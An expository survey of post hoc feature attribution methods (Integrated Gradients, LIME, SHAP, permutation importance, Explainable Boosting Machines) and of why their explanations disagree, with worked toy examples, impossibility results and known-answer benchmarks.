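A plain gradient looks only at the slope at the input. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the worked model, all three features equal α along the way, so the slope for the first drug is 0.5α, which rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 and averages 0.25. The slope for the second drug is the same, and the slope for smoking is always 0.3. The result is (0.25, 0.25, 0.3), the same as the Shapley values. With the baseline (0, 1, 0), both methods give (0.5, 0, 0.3).

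The attributions add up to the difference in score, a property called *completeness*, because adding up the slopes along a line gives the total change from one end to the other. Completeness would hold for any smooth path, but a curved path would usually divide the total differently. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan justify the straight line partly by symmetry, the principle that two features that play the same role in the model and have the same values should get equal credit.

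Captum approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and the number affects the accuracy. For example, a crude approximation that takes the slope at the end of each step gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) with one step, the same as the plain gradient. With ten steps, it gives each drug 0.275, and the attributions add up to 0.85 instead of 0.8. Captum's convergence delta measures this kind of error. According to the library's PyPI page, users should increase the number of steps if the delta is large.

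Integrated Gradients also uses the model's scores for inputs that may not exist, such as a patient whose smoking value is 0.5. Suppose we replace x₁·x₂ in the model with x₁²·x₂. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, every patient's score stays the same, and so do the Shapley values. But the Integrated Gradients attributions change to about (0.33, 0.17, 0.3) and now rank the first drug above smoking. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, since the two formulas differ for values between 0 and 1. However, the attributions depend on what the model does between 0 and 1, which training data containing only zeros and ones can't determine.

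Common baselines are a black image for vision models and an all-zero vector for text. The formula multiplies each average slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline, any black pixel in the photograph gets a score of exactly zero, even if the model recognises the animal by its black nose. Captum's GradientShap reduces the dependence on one baseline by averaging over several. It also samples random points on the lines between the baselines and the input instead of following each line in steps.

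Captum also includes DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation at the baseline and needs only one backward pass. On PyPI's toy network, DeepLIFT's scores match those of Integrated Gradients to four decimal places. However, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, so two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions.

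### LIME

LIME also fits a linear surrogate to altered copies of the input, but it weights the copies by how close they are to the original. For a table, the library works as follows:

1. It divides each numerical column into four ranges with equal numbers of training examples.
2. It creates 5,000 artificial rows by picking a range at random for every column and drawing a value from it.
3. It runs the model on each row and gives the row a weight of exp(−m / 2ν²), where m is the number of columns in which the row falls outside the patient's range and ν is the "kernel width".
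4. It fits a linear formula to the weighted scores, using at most ten features by default, and returns the coefficients.

A LIME score for glucose is therefore the estimated effect of having a glucose value in the same quartile as the patient's. For text and images, LIME deletes words or greys out patches, and each coefficient estimates the effect of one word or patch being present.

Suppose LIME draws all eight patients in the worked model equally often. If the kernel width is very large, all eight have the same weight, and each coefficient is the average score of the patients who have the feature minus the average score of those who don't. For the first drug that is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and for smoking it is 0.525 − 0.225 = 0.3, so LIME gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.3). This matches the formula that Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* for very wide kernels.

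If the width is very small, only the patient and the three neighbours who differ from her in one feature have any practical influence on the fit. A linear formula with an intercept and three feature coefficients fits their four scores exactly, with feature coefficients of (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). Changing the width therefore changes LIME's coefficients from the Shapley values to the occlusion values.

Between these extremes, each drug's coefficient is 0.5 / (1 + q), where q = exp(−1 / 2ν²) is the factor by which one changed feature reduces a row's weight. Smoking's coefficient stays at 0.3. According to LIME's documentation, the default width for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or about 1.30 here. That gives each drug a coefficient of 0.287, so smoking narrowly ranks first. Below a width of about 1.11, smoking ranks last. Garreau and von Luxburg give a slightly different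 default, √(0.75d), which would make each drug's coefficient 0.278.

The method does not determine which width is right, and the quality of the fit is a poor guide. LIME reports R², the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate reproduces. R² is 0.77 when all eight patients count equally and a perfect 1 when only four count, because four coefficients can fit almost any four scores. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) call the default width for text unsatisfactory "in many respects", partly because other widths can give different coefficients.

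LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to the difference in score. With all eight patients weighted equally, they add up to 0.8 only because this model's interaction involves just two features. For the score x₁·x₂·x₃, the same fit gives each feature 1/4, while the Shapley value is 1/3. The surrogate may also differ from the model at the input itself. The eight-patient fit gives the patient 0.775 instead of 0.9. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME and KernelSHAP solve the same kind of regression with different weights. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) also treats KernelSHAP as one case of fitting a simple model to a complex one near an input.

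Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough samples and no limit on the number of features, LIME's default version for tables ignores features the model doesn't use and scores a linear model's features in proportion to their coefficients. For models built from trees, they found misleading artefacts. They also note that LIME draws each column separately, which removes the correlations in the data and, in the diabetes dataset, could produce a 21-year-old who has been pregnant ten times.

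Greying out patches of an image can't reveal some kinds of model behaviour, whatever the settings. *Why Should I Trust You?* gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The method misses this because the tone isn't in any one patch.

### Importance over a whole dataset

*Permutation importance* is a global method. It shuffles one column of a test set, so that each patient gets someone else's value, and measures how much the model's error rises. It needs the true outcomes as well as the model.

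Suppose the eight patients are equally common and their true risks equal their scores, so the model starts with no error. Shuffling a drug's column gives half of the patients a different value, which changes their score only if they take the other drug. The average squared error rises by 0.0625 for each drug and by 0.045 for smoking, so smoking ranks last. If the user chooses average absolute error instead, it rises by 0.125 for each drug and by 0.15 for smoking, so smoking ranks first. The rankings differ because squaring gives more weight to the drugs' rarer but larger errors. Under either measure, a feature that the model ignores gets an importance of exactly zero. Shuffling also breaks correlations between features, as LIME's sampling does.

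A *global surrogate tree* is a small decision tree trained to imitate the whole model. The user runs the model on a dataset and trains the tree to predict the model's outputs instead of the true outcomes. The tree's splits are the explanation, and R² on new data measures how closely the tree's predictions match the model's.

For the worked model, a tree with one split divides the patients by smoking and reaches an R² of 0.32. A tree with two levels of splits also uses a drug, and R² rises to 0.55. Splitting on either drug improves the fit by the same amount, so this tree may use the first and omit the second, even though the model treats them identically. A tree with three levels reproduces all eight scores exactly. For a model with hundreds of features, a tree that accurate would be far too large to read, so the user has to choose between a readable tree and one that imitates the model well.

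### A model that is readable itself

InterpretML's Explainable Boosting Machine avoids this trade-off by replacing the complex model. Its score has the form

β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where fᵢ is a feature's curve and fᵢⱼ is a two-dimensional table for a pair of features. During training, the algorithm takes the features in turn, fits a very small tree on one feature to the error that remains, and adds a fraction of that tree to the model. After many rounds it adds up all of a feature's trees to get its curve. It then looks for pairs of features that explain some of the error left over. For a classifier, the terms add up to the log-odds.

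The library explains a prediction by reading off the value of each term for that patient, without sampling or a surrogate. These values add up exactly to the score. If the machine learned the worked score perfectly from equal numbers of each of the eight patients, it would start from the average of 0.375 and add 0.125 for each drug, 0.15 for smoking and 0.125 for the pair of drugs, to reach 0.9.

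Even here, the numbers depend on a convention. The original formula has no separate term for either drug, but the Explainable Boosting Machine credits each drug with 0.125 because it centres its terms on the average patient. For each of the eight patients, the two versions give the same score. The user also has to decide how many feature pairs to allow, and a model limited to pairs can't represent an effect that depends on three features at once. A hospital that already relies on a neural network would have to replace it to get these explanations, because an Explainable Boosting Machine trained on the same patients explains only its own predictions.

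## Why do explanations of the same prediction differ, and why is there no reference answer?

A hospital that keeps its neural network has to rely on post hoc methods, and people who use these methods at work often get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed.

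Almost all of them (24) said that the raw numbers aren't comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a total. They looked instead at which features ranked highest (21 people), whether the signs matched (19) and whether the top features were in the same order (18). One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

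### Measuring the disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of two explanations. Suppose one explanation of a loan decision lists income (+), debt (−) and age (+), in that order, and another lists income (−), age (+) and savings (+). With k = 3, the scores are:

| Measure | Counts a feature if both lists include it and | Score |
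| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | (no further condition) | 2/3 (income, age) |
| Rank agreement | it has the same position | 1/3 (income) |
| Sign agreement | it has the same sign | 1/3 (age) |
| Signed rank agreement | it has the same position and sign | 0 |

The other two measures compare the order of a whole set of features. *Rank correlation* is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that appear in the same order in both explanations.

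Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Gradient × Input. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value.

The experiments on tabular data used records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each, to train models that predict whether a program called COMPAS would rate a defendant as likely to reoffend. For the neural network, ten of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning that their feature rankings were closer to reversed than to identical. Feature agreement was higher, but with k = 5 this measure overstates agreement because any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, and random lists would score 0.71 on average. The methods disagreed more on a German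 credit dataset with 20 features.

For text, the task was to assign news sentences to topics. Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence, and found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Random orders would score about 0.02, so the explanations had something in common, but a user comparing two of them would rarely find the same word at the same rank.

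For images, how closely the methods agreed depended on whether they scored patches or single pixels. When LIME and KernelSHAP scored patches of a photograph, their feature agreement was 0.95 and their rank correlation was 0.90. When Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, their rank correlation was 0.001. The agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP is weak evidence that they were right, since both work by blanking the same patches. According to *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, strong disagreement is a reason not to trust a single explanation, but explanations that agree can still be wrong.

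### How people choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. Participants who saw a disagreement could pick one explanation or answer "it depends". They picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in only 7%.

A third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recent it was. Another 32% were that one explanation matched their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involved testing the network. Preferring the more intuitive explanation means choosing by plausibility, which would have favoured the muzzle over the snow in the husky experiment.

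Fourteen of the participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two said they would measure a property such as faithfulness.

Practitioners rarely ask about conflicting explanations on Stack Overflow, but many consider them a severe problem. Roy, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *From Questions to Insights*, read 663 Stack Overflow questions, mostly about SHAP and LIME, and found only 14 about conflicting explanations. They then surveyed 52 practitioners, and 22 of them (42%) rated disagreement between explanations "extremely severe", far more than gave any other problem that rating. Asked which problem affected their work most, 37% named disagreement and 19% named the difficulty of fitting the tools to their models.

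Roy and colleagues suggest that users notice conflicting results only after they get the software running. This seems plausible, because nobody can see a disagreement until two methods work. But 14 of the 52 survey respondents rated disagreement as mild or not severe at all. The researchers recruited through personal contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for users in general.

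### Where the differences come from

Explanations of the same prediction can differ because they measure different things. Suppose a model's score is 2x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 3). The gradient is (2, 1), which ranks x₁ first. Gradient × Input gives (2, 3), which ranks x₂ first. Both are correct, because the gradient measures how much the score changes per unit of each feature, while Gradient × Input measures how much the score would fall if that feature were set to zero.

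On tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found that Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. The first two methods measure slopes near the input, while the other two multiply a slope by a distance. Methods from different groups disagreed strongly.

Explanations also differ when features interact, because methods credit the interaction differently. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₁ averages zero and x₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are both 1. If we know nothing else about the input, learning x₁ does not change the expected score, because the two possible values of x₂ cancel out. If we already know the other features, learning x₁ changes it by 3. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between x₁ and x₂, so x₁ gets 1.5.

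Herbinger and colleagues reduce such conflicts by dividing the data into regions. Among inputs with x₂ = 1, all three calculations give x₁ a score of 3. They now give x₂ a score of zero, because it doesn't vary within the region. The methods agree because they now measure only effects within that region.

**Different baselines.** In the model with two drugs and smoking, one method can give several correct attributions for the same patient, depending on the baseline. A user who runs SHAP in one library and Integrated Gradients in another may therefore be comparing two baselines as well as two methods.

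**Correlated features.** In Herbinger and colleagues' example, x₃ is also −1 or 1, and x₄ varies around the value of x₃. Suppose we know only that x₄ = 1. A method that fills in x₃ independently of x₄ assigns x₄ a contribution of 2. A method that fills in x₃ with values that usually occur when x₄ = 1 assigns x₄ about 2.76, because x₃ is then probably 1 too.

Correlation can also make an explanation depend on which of several equally good models someone trained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two correlated features that play the same role in the data. For any model that relies more on one of them, there is an equally accurate model that relies more on the other, so their ranking can flip between models. In simulations with two equally strong features, it flipped nearly half the time. Using the version of SHAP that accounts for correlations didn't solve the problem. Each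 explanation may be faithful to its own model, but a scientist learns very little from either about which feature matters in the world.

Two runs of LIME or KernelSHAP can differ because both methods usually draw random samples. Krishna and colleagues largely ruled out this sampling noise as a cause of disagreement by increasing the number of samples until the results stopped changing. For the seven COMPAS features, they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets, which gives exact Shapley values. More computing time reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove disagreement between methods that measure different things.

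**Software defects.** Sometimes the library simply returns the wrong numbers. SHAP's release notes record several cases:

- Version 0.47.1, of March 2025, corrected wrong values for missing data in tree models built with newer versions of scikit-learn.
- Version 0.51.0, of March 2026, fixed a fault that made path-dependent TreeSHAP return "not a number" with small background datasets.
- Version 0.52.0, of May 2026, brought the results computed on graphics processors closer to those of the models they explain. The old code could send a missing value down a different branch of an XGBoost tree than the model itself did. It also mishandled the base value in models with several classes, so the attributions didn't add up to the right total.

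Programmers can catch such defects because the definition of a Shapley value fixes what the software should return. If an XGBoost tree sends patients with no recorded blood pressure to the left, an explanation that sends them to the right is wrong however importance is defined. For a small model, a programmer can calculate the Shapley values by brute force, using every subset of features, and compare them with the software's output. SHAP also automatically checks the total of the attributions, but this check, like Captum's convergence delta, can't detect whether the total is divided wrongly among the features. Version 0.52.0 added tests that compare the library's output with stored values.

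### Importance has no single definition

A check of this kind shows whether KernelSHAP has computed Shapley values correctly, but not whether Shapley values are the right thing to compute. Knowing every weight of the model doesn't settle that either. We know the model 2x₁ + x₂ completely, but we still can't say which feature matters more at (1, 3) until we define "matters". The definition gives us a reference answer, but it also determines which method is correct. The gradient is correct by definition if importance means the change in output per unit change in a feature, and KernelSHAP is if importance means the Shapley value for a given baseline.

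Lundberg and Lee proved that only one formula, the Shapley value, has their three properties, which could be a reason for everyone to adopt it as the reference. However, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that even exact Shapley values can be misleading. They define importance by logic. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were dropped, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

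One example with four yes-or-no features can be thought of as an alarm that sounds if it isn't muted and exactly one of its three sensors has fired. At the moment it isn't muted, no sensor has fired, and it is silent. The three quiet sensors guarantee this silence whether or not the alarm is muted, so the mute switch is irrelevant. Yet the mute switch has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, while each sensor gets −0.12.

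This happens because Shapley values also count situations in which the state of the sensors is unknown. The alarm sounds for 3 of the 16 possible inputs, all among the 8 in which it isn't muted. Learning that it isn't muted therefore doubles the chance of a sound from 3/16 to 3/8. The switch gets credit for that increase, although it makes no difference once we know that the sensors are quiet.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. In 12%, a relevant feature got a Shapley value of zero. Each function has 16 inputs and one bad case is enough to count, so the problem is less frequent than these percentages suggest. Their figures imply that an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% of all cases, and that it had the largest score, as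 in the alarm example, in 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the proof to functions with any number of yes-or-no features. The proof shows that the problem can occur in large models, but not how often it occurs in models that people train.

One objection is that the critics chose one definition of Shapley values among several. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that it is the established one, which Lundberg and Lee also use. A stronger objection is that logical relevance is only another definition of importance. It considers every combination of inputs, including those that never occur, and treats each input as either relevant or irrelevant, with no degrees between. Someone who asks why the alarm is less likely to sound than average might reasonably want to hear that the mute switch's setting makes it more likely to sound. The example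 shows that a user who reads the largest score as "this is why the alarm is silent" will be wrong, but not that SHAP calculates anything incorrectly.

The critics later narrowed their claim. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) argues that Shapley values can still be used for explanations if SHAP scores are redefined, because the fault lies in the function v that SHAP puts into Shapley's formula, not in the formula itself. In the alarm example, the same formula gives each sensor 1/3 and the mute switch 0 if v(S) is 1 when the set S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 when it isn't. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) reports that others have proposed replacing Shapley's formula, for instance with indices that political scientists use to measure voting power.

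### What an attribution can't tell its reader

Most users want a Shapley value to help them answer a practical question, such as whether a higher income would get the loan approved or whether the network reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) examines whether an attribution can answer such questions.

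Their main theorem covers every method that has both *completeness* and *linearity*. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference in score. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own curve would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

A model with one feature shows how the proof works. An applicant earns $50,000, the model gives her a score of 0.6, and around that income a higher income raises the score. The baseline is an income of zero. Completeness then forces the attribution to be 0.6 minus the model's score at zero:

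| Score at an income of zero | Attribution of income | Effect of earning slightly more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | +0.4 | Score rises |
| 0.6 | 0 | Score rises |
| 0.9 | −0.3 | Score rises |

One could make the same table for models in which earning more lowers the score. Any attribution is therefore compatible with any behaviour near $50,000, and can't reveal that behaviour alone. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

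The theorem has two conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, with at least part of the baseline outside the range that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Under these conditions, any rule for reading the attribution satisfies

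specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both rates refer to the worst case among the possible models. If a rule is sure to have at least an 80% chance of recognising a model in which earning more helps, there is also a model in which earning more hurts that it will misjudge at least 80% of the time. Ignoring the attribution and guessing does equally well.

The theorem is about what a user can conclude from the numbers that SHAP and Integrated Gradients return. These methods have both properties, so Sarpong and Commey read too much into the theorem when they summarise it as a proof that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once. An attribution of −0.3 is still a true statement about the difference between this applicant and the baseline. The theorem also allows for any model in the class, including strange ones that training might rarely produce.

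Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method was reliably better than guessing on images.

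Part of this experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The test treated an attribution above a threshold as a prediction that raising the feature would raise the output. Even in a linear model, SHAP gives a feature with a positive coefficient a negative attribution when its value is below average, because it multiplies the coefficient by the difference from the average. The test would therefore do little better than guessing on a linear model, although dividing the attribution by that difference gives the right answer. This probably also explains why Integrated Gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, since no difference is then negative. The test does match how people read attributions, though. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect.

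One response to the theorem is to restrict the models. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation *informative* if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone does not. In the paper's November 2026 version, they prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative once depth is limited. SHAP values for a patient depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that patient. A tree of unlimited depth can isolate those inputs in tiny branches and predict anything elsewhere. A tree of depth K cannot always do this, because it has at most 2ᴷ leaves.

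Günther and colleagues find the same result for gradients, which are informative if the slope can't change too fast. However, this is a weak requirement, because an explanation counts as informative if it rules out a single pattern. A tree limited to depth 10 can still have 1,024 leaves, and a sum of many shallow trees can behave like one much deeper tree. Günther and colleagues also show that SHAP can be exact and still uninformative. For a model that adds up one curve per feature, SHAP returns the exact height of each curve at the patient's value, relative to the average. If the curves can jump anywhere, we can't infer anything from these heights about a patient with slightly different values.

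*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a question first, then running the model on altered inputs to answer it. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials have an over 90% chance of finding such an effect if only one feature changes. If ten features change together, such as the pixels of a watermark, the same chance requires about 20,000 trials. The model's outputs then serve as the reference answer, but only for that question. They don't determine how to divide a harm of 0.5 between two drugs that cause it only in combination.

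## What do benchmarks with known answers show?

Running a model on altered inputs gives a reference answer to one question about one prediction. In a *known-answer benchmark*, researchers decide in advance which features matter, build a dataset or model to match, and check whether attribution methods find those features. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes features that determine the target in the data from features that influence the model's output. Many benchmarks use the features that determine the target as a stand-in for those that influence the output, which can make a faithful explanation look wrong.

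### Data from a known formula

The easiest way to know the answer is to generate the data. A researcher draws random features, computes the target from a few of them, trains a model and expects attributions to identify the features in the formula. But the model may not have learned that formula. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset whose target depends on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A model can use C and D instead and still be very accurate, but a faithful attribution to C and D then counts as wrong.

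Researchers still take this risk. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) scores attributions for trained networks against the formula that generated the data, using only the inputs that the network classified correctly, which were about 92% of the test set for the simplest formula and 84% for one with interactions. A correct classification is weak evidence of which features the network used. Moustafa's *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* generates 4,082 tables in which every row has its own list of relevant features, and keeps 11 that range from easy to hard for a standard model to learn. The overall score gives more weight to the harder tables, where the model is least likely to have learned the rules.

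OpenXAI's own generator draws clusters of points, makes the features independent within each cluster, and gives each cluster its own relevant features. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model trained on such data must follow the formula. But these clusters lack the correlations that make real data difficult to explain.

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) kept the correlations between features. Its library, XAI-Bench, generates features from a known distribution, trains a model on them and computes the model's exact Shapley values. Agarwal and colleagues cite the criticism that models trained on XAI-Bench's data may not follow the formula that generated the labels. This doesn't affect the Shapley values, because they are computed from the trained model's outputs.

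For a neural network whose features had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each method's scores correlated with the exact Shapley values:

| Method | Correlation with exact Shapley values |
| --- | --- |
| SHAPR, a version of KernelSHAP for correlated features | 0.93 |
| SHAP | 0.81 |
| LIME | 0.71 |
| MAPLE, which also fits local surrogate models | 0.53 |

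This ranking depends partly on which values are treated as correct. The exact values fill in an absent feature with values that are typical given the other features, as SHAPR does. Ordinary SHAP treats the features as independent, so it loses points for estimating a different quantity. Other scores in the same library gave different rankings. On a simulated wine-quality dataset, MAPLE came first on a score that involves retraining the model, but did barely better than random numbers on one that replaces single features.

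Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) used XAI-Bench to compare five methods and found that MAPLE beat the Shapley-based ones when features were highly correlated. Correlation strength affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did. Quality also fell as the number of features grew, especially for LIME, and exact methods became infeasible beyond ten features. A bank with 50 correlated columns therefore could not compute this kind of answer exactly.

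### Models that match the formula exactly

With a small logical formula, researchers can check the model on every possible input. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) generated random formulas with three to ten true-or-false variables and trained a network on each until it made no mistakes.

Even then, the formula doesn't determine how important each variable is. Suppose either of two drugs is enough to cause harm and the patient takes both. In an earlier benchmark, a variable was relevant only if changing it alone would change the result, so neither drug would count as relevant. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues instead use the *degree of responsibility*, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before this one becomes decisive. Each drug gets 1/2, because the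 patient would have to stop the other drug first.

They measured how far each method's attributions diverged from these responsibilities, where 0 is a perfect match. For the hardest formulas with ten variables, Integrated Gradients scored 0.105, a Shapley method 0.269 and KernelSHAP 0.303. Their own method, B-ReX, scored best at 0.072, which is unsurprising because it is designed to estimate responsibility.

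Shapley values can differ from responsibilities even when the software computes both perfectly. Suppose harm requires smoking and at least one of two drugs, and a patient smokes and takes both drugs. Smoking has a responsibility of 1 and each drug has 1/2. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.5 for smoking and 0.25 for each drug. With a baseline of no smoking and no drugs, the Shapley values are 0.67 for smoking and 0.17 for each drug.

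But differences in definition can't explain all the results. For formulas that use only "and", the Shapley method ranked exactly the right variables at the top for 88% of inputs, while KernelSHAP did so for 7%, although both estimate Shapley values. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues used Captum's default settings, so KernelSHAP probably drew too few samples. A poor score may be a reason to change a method's settings before abandoning it.

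*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets each network's weights by hand instead of training it. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, as a unit test checks one part of a program. One tests conflicting features, such as a normal temperature that would usually lower a patient's predicted risk but means little after a fever-reducing drug. In another, some features add the same amount to every class's score and so can't affect the prediction.

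This last test exposed a fault in Captum. Its version of DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on the hand-written networks, where every other method had an error of zero. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step to the wrong kind of output. When they explained the right output and applied the step there, the error fell to zero. The finding doesn't depend on a disputed definition of importance, because these features have no effect on the prediction.

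*BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027; presented in August 2026) does the same for images by constructing networks whose pixel contributions are known exactly. The methods tested highlighted every instance of a concept even when only some instances affected the output. They also failed to explain predictions that depended on the absence of a feature.

### Cues inserted into real data

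Hand-written networks differ from the ones people use. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary image networks but altered the data so that the networks had to rely on a known cue. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds could not be used to predict the label. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blur, to every photograph with one of the labels. A network that does much better than chance on new photographs must be using the artefact.

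Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. For these networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall in the region where the artefact is or could have been. SHAP did best of the five methods, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. Random attribution would have placed 40% there. No method came consistently close to 100%, and SHAP's performance varied greatly with the type of artefact.

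The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. This matters because a network can learn to base a label on a missing watermark. An explanation of an unmarked photograph might then highlight the bird's wing when the network had reacted to the corner without a watermark.

Random labels make this test convincing. Yang and Kim's earlier *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) used images of objects pasted onto scenes. It compared pairs of models and pairs of images for which the relative importance of features was supposed to be known, and found that some methods were more prone to false positives than others. Zhou and colleagues object that a model trained to recognise the scene could ignore the object completely, even if the object is correlated with the label. A low score for the object might then be right.

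*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. The question determines which objects are relevant, but a network might still use the other objects as a shortcut to the answer.

### Regions that people mark

In photographs without inserted cues, people can outline the region they consider relevant, and researchers can measure how much of the attribution falls inside it. This tests whether an explanation is plausible to people. LIME's faithful explanation of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would fail, because an annotator would outline the animal. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may use real patterns in the data that nobody has discovered yet, which could lead even an expert to reject a correct explanation.

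*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) rejects outlines of objects for this reason and instead places six kinds of geometric shape on crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures. It still has to assume that the network relies on the shapes. This assumption can be wrong. When Lee and colleagues trained networks on images in which certain shapes tended to appear on certain backgrounds, about half of the attribution fell on the background, probably because the networks were using it.

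Another solution is to take the answer from the trained network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds with six parts, such as a beak and wings. They remove one part, show what was behind it and record how far the network's score falls. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the edited images are not off-distribution. This works even for an inaccurate network, since the answer describes what the network does. They also extend the approach to silhouettes, time series and tables, and find significant limitations in the nine methods they test.

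The known answer is then the occlusion score by definition. For the earlier patient who takes two drugs that are harmful only together, it would be (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), and the exact Shapley values of (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) would count as inaccurate. The known answer also shares occlusion's weakness, and could give zero to both the wings and the tail if either alone were enough to recognise the bird.

### The coefficients of a linear model

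A linear model seems to provide a known correct explanation, because anyone can read its coefficients. Several evaluation measures, including some in OpenXAI, use these coefficients as the reference for every input. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object to this, using the example of a two-feature model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3.

Suppose both features average zero. For the input (1, 1), they contribute 0.7 and 0.3 to the output, which matches the order of the coefficients. For the input (0.1, 2), they contribute 0.07 and 0.6. SHAP would correctly rank the second feature higher, but its rank agreement with the coefficients would be zero. Plain gradients would get a perfect score for every input, because the gradient of a linear model is its list of coefficients.

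Rawal and colleagues also object that measures such as rank agreement compare only order and signs, so the explanations (0.9, 0.1) and (0.51, 0.49) both perfectly match a model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3. Their 2026 paper adds a second model, with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3, that makes similar predictions. The second model relies less on the first feature, but every possible explanation gets the same score for both models.

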